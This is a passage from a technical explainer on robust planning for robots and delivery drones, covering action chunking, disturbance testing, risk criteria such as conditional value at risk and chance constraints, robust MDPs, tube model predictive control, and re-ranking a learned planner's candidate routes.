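Here random(t) is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 drawn anew at each step, σ sets the typical size of the error, and ρ sets how much of each error carries over to the next step. Because errors carry over, the pushes on the robot last for a while, as a gust would, instead of averaging out like a tremor.

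On the two tasks tested this way, every policy almost always succeeded when the errors were absent. As the errors grew, the policy that executed eight actions at a time, or 0.8 seconds of motion, did worst on average. The paper's own method, Adaptive Mean Flow, did best. It makes a new prediction after every action but starts from the previous prediction, changing the nearest actions little and later ones more freely. This keeps the motion smooth without making the robot wait for a chunk of actions to end.

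Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that action chunking improves performance, often by a lot. They ran each method 50 times on each of three tasks with a real robot arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster. A policy that executed ten actions at a time clearly outperformed the same network when it took a new observation after every action. The table shows some of their success rates in simulation, in per cent.

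| Tasks | New observation after every action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Square (fine assembly) | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang (fine assembly) | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The last two columns help to explain why chunks work. A policy with a fixed delay chooses each action separately, but from an observation several steps old. It beats chunks on LIBERO-90, so executing a series of actions without looking can't be what makes chunks successful there. Lazzati and colleagues give three other reasons:

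- Human demonstrators pause. In one task, they stop for several steps when the gripper reaches a drawer handle. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that sees only that image can't tell whether to wait or pull. An older image from before the pause gives it a better clue.
- Older observations contain less accumulated error. For smooth, predictable motion, the researchers prove that a single-step policy's error can double at every step in the worst case, or grow by a factor of 1,024 in ten steps. With chunks of ten, or a delay of ten, the factor is about 11, provided the policy predicts the demonstrator well that far ahead.
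- A chunk mixes predictions from observations of different ages, which works like combining the opinions of several models. When the researchers picked a random delay at every step, the policy nearly matched chunks on Tool Hang, where a fixed delay fell well short.

#### How far the two results conflict

The findings about robustness are compatible, because the experiments in Lazzati and colleagues' main comparisons contain no added disturbances. Their explanation also fits the other result. If chunks succeed partly because they rely on older observations, they should also be slow to respond to a push. A chunked policy can therefore perform better without disturbances and still lose more of its success rate when they are added.

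The two studies differ on undisturbed tasks. Vaaler and colleagues ran one network on 12 simulated tasks, using both chunks of eight actions and single actions. The average scores were almost the same, 0.67 for chunks and 0.69 for single actions. Chunks did better at stacking a block (0.67 against 0.43) but worse at closing a box (0.31 against 0.59) and at pushing blocks into moving target zones (0.21 against 0.31).

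Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Their policies received nine past observations, which should make a pause easier to recognise, whereas the policies in the other study received only one at a time. This would fit Zeng and colleagues' argument that chunks compensate for missing memory. Also, eight of the 12 tasks used demonstrations from trained programs, which may not pause as people do. Neither study isolated the effect of these differences, so the explanation remains a guess.

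The evidence on robustness from real robots is inconclusive. Vaaler and colleagues didn't include a plain single-step policy in their real-world tests. When picking up a moving block from a conveyor belt, Adaptive Mean Flow succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and the chunked policy in 19. When pushing a T-shaped block into place, Adaptive Mean Flow succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and the chunked policy in 7. Either difference could be due to chance. Adaptive Mean Flow also computes its actions faster, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chunk length.

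For the drone, the team should fly the same network with several execution horizons, such as one, three and five actions, both in calm air and in gusts. If five actions work best in calm air and one works best in gusts, the choice depends on how often the drone will meet gusts.

### How to read the ranking

A vulnerable action can still be the right one. The drone has to turn in front of the wall, and its turn was correct in the undisturbed flight. The turn ranks first only because the plan leaves little room for a delay. The best remedy may be to change a different action, for example by slowing down earlier, so that a late turn does less harm. But if disturbing an action *raises* the margin, the original action may have been a poor choice.

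A developer who examines only the decisions ranked most important could also miss why one policy performs worse than another. When Pouget and colleagues compared a strong and a weak policy for the cart and pole, the two agreed on 80% of the actions in the top tenth of the ranking and differed mostly in lower-ranked states.

A policy that receives new observations may recover from a disturbance that ruins a fixed plan, or it may overreact and make things worse. If the turn comes a second late, for example, a policy might detect the wall and steer harder, keeping a margin of 0.3 m where the fixed plan had −0.3 m. The loss of margin then measures the combined effect of the delay and the policy's response. Comparing this margin with the one from running the recorded actions as a fixed plan under the same delay shows how much the response contributes.

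A policy may choose different actions after a disturbance, so "delay the fourth action" can mean something different in each run. It is better to tie the disturbance to a time or place, such as the first command issued within 5 m of the wall.

The ranking also depends on the replacement action. If the drone hovers instead of turning, it only arrives late, but if it keeps flying straight, it hits the wall. Pouget and colleagues point out that in the cart-and-pole task, a default of always "push right" would make the states in which the pole leans left seem more important than those in which it leans right, although the task is symmetrical.

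They repeated their experiments with random actions as the default. The pruned policies did about as well as before or slightly worse, and in most games the difference was at most 10%. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular default, but it doesn't show that both defaults ranked the same decisions first. For the drone, the evaluator should choose replacements that a real fault could cause. After a lost command, the drone usually continues its last movement, while an autopilot timeout may make it hover, so the evaluator should test both and rank the decisions separately for each.

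## Choosing a robust plan over the cheapest one

In the five-action example, slowing down earlier would make a late turn less dangerous, but the delivery would take longer. A planner that minimises only time won't choose to slow down earlier, so someone has to decide how much extra delivery time to accept for a more robust plan.

### Why optimised plans leave so little room

Suppose a planner looks for a drone's quickest route around a right-angled corner while keeping it at least 1.5 m from the wall. Cutting the corner more closely always saves time, so the quickest permitted route passes exactly 1.5 m from the wall, with no margin. If the drone's real position varies evenly to both sides of the planned path, about half of all flights violate the limit.

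A small extra margin often adds little flight time. Planning the turn 0.3 m wider adds about 0.4 m to the route, or 0.2 seconds at 2 m per second. If the drone's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, this cuts violations from 50% to about 0.1%. A much larger margin may require a different route. The drone's 50-second route, which stays 3 m from everything, takes nine seconds longer than the one that passes 1.6 m from a wall.

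Optimised plans also depend heavily on the planner's information being correct. Ivanov and Campbell (2018), in *Secure Minimum Time Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty*, simulated a robot whose map comes from a server that may be out of date or hacked. The fastest path, planned to take 1.67 seconds, went close around a known obstacle. Another obstacle, which wasn't on the map, stood behind the corner. The robot had a controller for avoiding unexpected obstacles, but the robot saw this one too late and hit it.

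Their own planner lets the robot enter a position only if it has already seen all the space it might need for an emergency manoeuvre from there. The robot therefore slowed down before the corner, kept further from the known obstacle and stopped in time. Its planned path took 2.50 seconds, about 50% longer than the fastest one, and needed 55 to 100 seconds of computing, compared with 12 to 25.

### Six ways to compare two plans

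Suppose the drone can fly through an alley (plan A) or around the block (plan B). Plan A uses 10% of the drone's battery charge normally and 40% in strong wind, which the alley funnels. Plan B uses 14% normally and 18% in strong wind. One flight in ten meets strong wind, and the operator wants no flight to use more than 25%.

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without disturbance | 10 | 14 | A |
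| Expected cost | 13 | 14.4 | A |
| Average cost over the worst fifth of flights | 25 | 16 | B |
| Worst-case cost | 40 | 18 | B |
| Probability of using more than 25% | 10% | 0% | B |
| Smallest margin to the 25% limit | −15 | 7 | B |

Choosing the plan with the lowest expected energy use suits an operator who makes many deliveries and can tolerate an occasional one that uses much more. Over 1,000 flights, plan A saves the equivalent of 14 full battery charges. But if more than about 15% of flights meet strong wind, plan B also uses less energy on average.

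The worst-case criterion ignores probability, so it would select plan B even if strong wind occurred only once in a million flights. It makes sense when a single bad outcome is unacceptable or when the probability of a bad outcome is unknown.

The average over the worst fifth of flights, called conditional value at risk, is a compromise. Strong wind accounts for half of that fifth here, so plan A's average is (40 + 10) / 2 = 25. Plan B would still have the better average for any share up to the worst 65% of flights.

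A chance constraint sets a maximum probability of breaking a limit, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest expected cost that meets the constraint. If at most 5% of flights may use more than 25% of the charge, plan A doesn't qualify. If the maximum is 10%, plan A qualifies, and the planner picks it because it has the lowest expected cost. The size of the violation makes no difference, so a flight that uses 26% of the charge counts the same as one that drains the battery. In Schaffer (2005), *Probabilistic Reasoning for Plan Robustness*, a planner that took probabilities into account violated fewer constraints during execution than a conventional one, but the benefit shrank as the accepted level of risk increased.

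An evaluator can also choose the plan with the larger signal temporal logic (STL) margin, but only after executing both plans under disturbance. Without wind, plan A has the larger margin, 15 points against 11.

### What robustness costs

A robust plan pays for itself if failures are expensive enough:

break-even cost of a failure = extra cost of the robust plan / reduction in the probability of failure

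Percassi and colleagues' slow car plan takes 25 time units and their fast one takes 17. With errors of up to 1% in drag and acceleration, the midpoints of their intervals give success rates of about 99.5% for the slow plan and 57% for the fast one. The two plans break even on average if a failure adds about 19 time units, which is the 8 units saved by the fast plan divided by the 0.425 difference in success rates. The last column in the table uses the ends of the intervals instead.

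| Largest error | Failures that the slow plan avoids | Break-even cost of a failure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.5 per 100 runs | 19 | 17–21 |
| 5% | 9.5 per 100 runs | 84 | 62–133 |
| 10% | 4.5 per 100 runs | 178 | 100–800 |

The break-even cost rises with the error because both plans then fail in most runs, so the eight extra time units prevent fewer failures.

If a failure only means starting again, the slow plan is still quicker overall. At 1% error, it needs an average of 25 / 0.995, or about 25 time units per success, while the fast plan needs 17 / 0.57, or about 30. At 5% error, the slow plan averages 125 and the fast plan 162. These averages assume that every attempt has new errors. A car whose engine is 4% too weak will still be too weak on the next attempt, so repeating either plan would be pointless. It would be better to measure the acceleration and make a new plan.

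#### An early comparison

*Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, a 1994 paper now available online (Pimentel and Brem, 2013), describes this trade-off. A simulated robot arm stacks five numbered blocks and has time for six actions. Each attempt to pick up or stack a block succeeds 72% of the time. A block scores its number times its height in the stack, so the arm should put the high numbers on top.

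The planner converts each final score to a value V between 0 and 1 and maximises the expected value of

utility = V^(1 − R)

where R is the robustness factor. A higher R makes the planner more cautious. For example, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth as much as a certain 0.25 when R is 0.5, but only as much as a certain 0.18 when R is 0.6.

With R = 0.5, the planner first builds up a tall stack and then puts blocks 5 and 4 on top. This helps only if at least the first four actions succeed. With R = 0.6, it immediately moves block 5 to a lower stack, which takes only two successful actions.

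| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over 10,000 simulations | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |
| Best possible score | 51 | 43 |

The cautious plan lowers the average score by less than 2% and the standard deviation by 29%. Part of the drop in standard deviation comes from losing the highest scores, which is not a benefit. But Pimentel and Brem report that the cautious plan is also less likely to end with a score below 23.

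### Robust Markov decision processes

A policy can respond to the wind, but it also has to weigh likely costs against worst cases. Engineers often compute policies with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that lists a machine's states, its possible actions, the cost of each step and the probability of each next state. An ordinary MDP treats the probabilities as known. A robust MDP contains a set of possible probabilities and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them. Its Bellman equation, which relates the cost from one state to the costs from the next, is

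V(s) = min over a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of [ sum over s′ of P(s′) × (cost(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)) ] ]

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost the machine can guarantee from state s onwards. U(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that might apply after action a in state s, and P is one of them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight.

Suppose weather records show only that between 5% and 20% of flights meet strong wind. Choosing between the alley and the block is a single step, so there are no later costs to discount. Both plans cost the most when the probability is 20%. Plan A then costs 10 + 30 × 0.20 = 16 and plan B costs 14 + 4 × 0.20 = 14.8, so plan B is the robust choice. If better records narrowed the range to between 5% and 15%, the worst-case costs would be 14.5 for plan A and 14.6 for plan B. Collecting data can therefore justify choosing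 the plan that costs less when there is no strong wind.

For longer problems, a program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient ways to compute the right-hand side, both in 2005.

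#### One worst case per state

The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the errors no longer shrink in this way without some form of this assumption. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that for general sets, even finding the worst-case result of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on large problems.

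The assumption can be very pessimistic. In a problem like one of Grand-Clément's examples, a drone repeatedly chooses between two gates, one of which is locked. The drone earns a reward of 1 whenever it picks the open gate. Each trip takes two steps, and γ is 0.9.

- If the lock can move to whichever gate the drone picks, the drone can't guarantee any reward. The equation above makes this assumption.
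- If the lock can move between trips but must be in place before the drone picks, the drone can toss a coin each time and earn a total of 2.37.
- If the lock never moves, the drone can toss a coin once, remember the result and use the open gate from then on, for a total of 4.29.

In the most pessimistic model, a drone facing a permanently locked gate would therefore appear unable to succeed. *Efficient Algorithms* covers the less extreme assumption behind the coin toss, that each state has one worst case for all actions. For many uncertainty sets of this kind, it reduces the calculation to a few simpler problems.

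### Tube model predictive control

Model predictive control computes a short plan, executes its first action, and plans again from the new state. The "tube" version adds a feedback rule that pulls the machine back towards the planned path and a limit on how far disturbances can still push it away.

Suppose the wind pushes the drone at most 0.04 m sideways in each tenth of a second, and the feedback rule corrects 40% of the current offset. Then

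offset(t+1) = 0.6 × offset(t) + push(t)

If the drone's offset from the path is no more than 0.10 m, its next offset is at most 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.10 m. A drone that starts inside a tube of radius 0.10 m around the path therefore never leaves it. The planner keeps the path at least 1.60 m from every obstacle, so the drone stays at least 1.5 m away. Without feedback, the same wind could push the drone 0.4 m off the path in one second.

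The guarantee depends on every number in the calculation. If the drone's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 0.05 m, the radius grows to 0.15 m. If the wind is twice as strong as assumed, the radius doubles. A learned component can propose the path while a conventional controller keeps the drone in the tube. But if a learned policy controls the motors directly, engineers usually can't calculate a radius, and the offsets measured in tests don't give a firm upper limit.

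*MTL Robustness for Path Planning with A\** (Alqahtani, Riley and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone planner that also surrounds the path with safe space. The drone must reach a target while avoiding moving radars, jammers and missile launchers. The planner converts time and fuel to distances so that all terms share a unit, then minimises path cost minus the margin by which the path satisfies its temporal-logic requirements. When fuel or time runs short, it lets the drone enter radar and jamming range but never missile range. If an enemy moves, the planner first looks for a safe path within the existing space and replans only if there is none. Alqahtani and colleagues report that, in their simulator, the planner produced faster and safer paths than a standard search algorithm.

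### When the model of an action is incomplete

When engineers don't know exactly what an action needs or does, the method in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets them list possible preconditions and effects, each with a probability. Every combination of these gives one complete model of the world. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds.

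Their small example is a plan with two actions. The first achieves the goal unless it needs a condition that is missing. The second is a backup that may also achieve the goal. The plan fails only if the first action needs the missing condition and the backup doesn't work. If each of these has a probability of 0.5, the plan's robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the first action is 90% likely to need the condition, robustness falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

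Repeating an action doesn't help here, because the uncertain fact doesn't change between attempts. If a robot's gripper is too weak for heavy containers, it will fail every time, so a robust plan needs a different robot.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a task in which robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots have a 70% chance of being unable to do it, so using k manufacturers gives a robustness of 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.30 for one manufacturer, 0.51 for two and 0.83 for five. With five manufacturers available, the planner returned a 48-action plan for a required robustness of 0.3 and a 66-action plan for 0.4, but no plan exists for 0.9.

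The increase from 48 to 66 actions overstates how many extra actions robustness requires. With only two manufacturers available, the same planner reached 0.5 in 42 actions, and that plan would also work with five. The planner doesn't try to keep plans short, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that many of its plans are longer than necessary. In a second task, where satellites take pictures, plan length rose from 37 to 53 actions when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.6.

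### Plans that outside events cannot break

Chrpa and Karpas's opponent method checks whether outside events can break a finished plan, but doesn't produce a better plan if they can. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) presents an algorithm that builds a robust plan from the start. The algorithm keeps a list of "affected" facts, which outside events could have changed by that point in the plan, and at every step allows only actions whose preconditions those events cannot alter.

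1. Start in the initial state with an empty plan, and find all the affected facts.
2. If the goal holds and contains no affected facts, return the plan.
3. Otherwise, choose an action whose preconditions hold and contain no affected facts. If no choice leads to the goal, report that no robust plan exists.
4. Add the action to the plan and update the state.
5. Remove from the list any fact that the action sets without needing it as a precondition, because its earlier value no longer matters.
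6. If the action could help to trigger an event, check all the facts that aren't on the list. If it couldn't, check only the facts removed in step 5. Then return to step 2.

To check whether a fact is affected, the algorithm applies the opponent method to the actions chosen so far, but the opponent now tries to change that fact. The fact is affected if the opponent can change it.

#### A ship with little fuel

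Suppose an underwater vehicle must cross a shipping lane that is five cells long. A ship in the top cell has fuel for two moves down the lane, so it could occupy any of the top three cells. The vehicle can safely cross through either of the bottom two.

The researchers' older planning method uses the quick check described earlier, which ignores the ship's fuel consumption. It treats all five cells as possibly occupied and reports that no robust plan exists.

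A second version of the new algorithm uses that quick, pessimistic check to save time. If the check shows that a fact can't change, the fact is safe. An optimistic check finds some of the events that can certainly happen, so any fact they change is affected. The algorithm runs the full check only where these two checks disagree, here in the bottom two cells.

#### Guarantees and speed

Both versions are complete, meaning they find a robust plan if one exists and otherwise correctly report that none does. With a suitable search method, they also return the cheapest robust plan. However, deciding whether a single fact is affected is PSPACE-complete, so it is in general as hard as ordinary planning, and the time needed may grow exponentially with problem size.

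Chrpa and Karpas tested the methods on 36 small problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Both new versions answered all 36 correctly. The older method answered 27 correctly and wrongly reported that the other nine had no robust plan. The table gives the times in seconds for the last problem in each setting, all using the same search method.

| Setting | Older method | New algorithm | New algorithm with quick checks |
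|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicles | 650 | 134 | 155 |
| Underwater vehicle that can dive | 5.9 | 425 | 2.9 |
| Robots carrying fragile items | 9.1 | 805 | 5.2 |
| Ships with limited fuel | Wrong answer | 455 | 97 |
| Dogs on leashes | Wrong answer | 177 | 187 |

The quick checks help most with the fragile items. On that problem, the basic version needed more than 30,000 full checks, while the version with quick checks needed none. A planner for a real mission could therefore use the version with quick checks by default, but neither version is guaranteed to finish before the mission starts.

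### Objections to robust plans

Planning for the worst case can make a system too cautious or leave it with no plan. If obstacles on both sides of a gap leave the drone's path 1.65 m of clearance, a tube of radius 0.10 m fits but one of 0.20 m doesn't. The ship policies that Müller and colleagues trained on failures obeyed the traffic rules more often but reached their goals less often. SafeDrive's slowness is a weaker example because caution may not explain its low score.

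This objection is strong when the worst case is unlikely and its consequences mild. The evaluator can then use a chance constraint or the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, or collect data that justifies a smaller set of disturbances. But it is weak when a failure could injure someone. If no plan is safe in the expected wind, the operator should learn this before take-off and postpone the flight.

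A second objection is that a plan is robust only to the disturbances in its model. The slow car plan tolerates errors in drag but not in acceleration. Ivanov and Campbell's planner allows for errors in the map but not in the sensors. Chrpa and Karpas's algorithm protects a plan only against listed events. Every robust plan has this limitation, and optimisation makes it worse. The cheapest plan that withstands winds of up to 8 m per second may fail at 8.1, just as the fastest route has no margin at the 1.5 m limit. The remedy is to run a new failure search on the chosen plan, with stronger disturbances and kinds missing from the planner's model.

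#### Replanning instead

Frequent replanning may do better than any fixed sequence, however robust. Suppose the drone can measure the wind at the entrance to the alley and turn back if it is strong, which reduces plan A's cost in strong wind from 40 to 20. Plan A's expected cost is then 11 and its average cost over the worst fifth of cases is 15, both lower than plan B's. Plan B is still better in the worst case, where it costs 18 and plan A costs 20.

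Replanning works only if the drone detects the disturbance in time, computes a new plan quickly and still has a safe way out. Percassi and colleagues point out that replanning can take a lot of computing and disrupt operations. *Robust AI Planning* (2025) adds that common planning programs need more memory and processing power than embedded computers can easily provide, and may return no answer. It proposes dedicated hardware that could replan in real time.

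A robust sequence is the better choice when the machine can't observe its surroundings well, as is often the case underwater, or when a wrong action is irreversible. In most other cases, it makes sense to combine a robust sequence with the ability to react. In Ivanov and Campbell's simulation, the robot on the fast path reacted to the unexpected obstacle but still collided because the path had left it no room. The robust path succeeded because it left the robot able to react safely.

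### Re-ranking a learned planner's proposals

Many learned planners can propose several plans for the same situation. The plan a planner ranks highest is often the one most like its training data, but that similarity is weak evidence of how well the plan will work in wind. A team can choose among the plans by executing them in simulation.

1. Generate several candidates and add a cautious route from a conventional planner, in case all the learned ones share a weakness.
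2. Discard any candidate that violates the requirement without disturbances.
3. Draw one set of disturbances, including errors in the drone's estimated starting position, and use the same set for every candidate.
4. Execute each candidate with the controller that will fly the real drone, and record its cost and margin.
5. Apply a criterion chosen in advance.
6. Test the winner again under new disturbances.

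Suppose four candidate routes remain after step 2, and the team flies each in the same 300 simulated winds. The team wants the fastest route that violates the clearance limit in at most 1% of flights.

| Route | Average time | Flights that violated the limit | Average margin in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner's favourite) | 41 s | 57 of 300 | −0.2 m |
| 2 | 44 s | 12 of 300 | 0.1 m |
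| 3 | 47 s | 0 of 300 | 0.5 m |
| 4 (conventional planner) | 50 s | 0 of 300 | 1.1 m |

The team picks route 3. If 300 flights along this route in new winds also finish without a violation, they support a success rate of at least 99.0% for clearance in the simulator.

The team needs the second test because the best result in a group may be partly luck. Suppose eight routes each violate the limit in 4% of winds, and the team tests each route in only 50 winds. If the routes fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one shows no violations.

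The procedure in this example takes 1,500 simulations. One computer would need about five days to run them at five minutes each, which is acceptable for a delivery route that the drone will fly for months. The drone would need a much simpler simulator to re-rank plans during a flight, and it could look only a few seconds ahead. If the policy produces actions in chunks, the simulation also needs to keep running the policy after each candidate chunk ends, because a chunk can finish safely but leave the drone heading for a wall.

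If no candidate meets the criterion, the drone shouldn't fly the least bad one by default. Before take-off, it can wait for calmer weather. In the air, it can hover while the planner generates new candidates, provided the team has tested hovering in the same wind.
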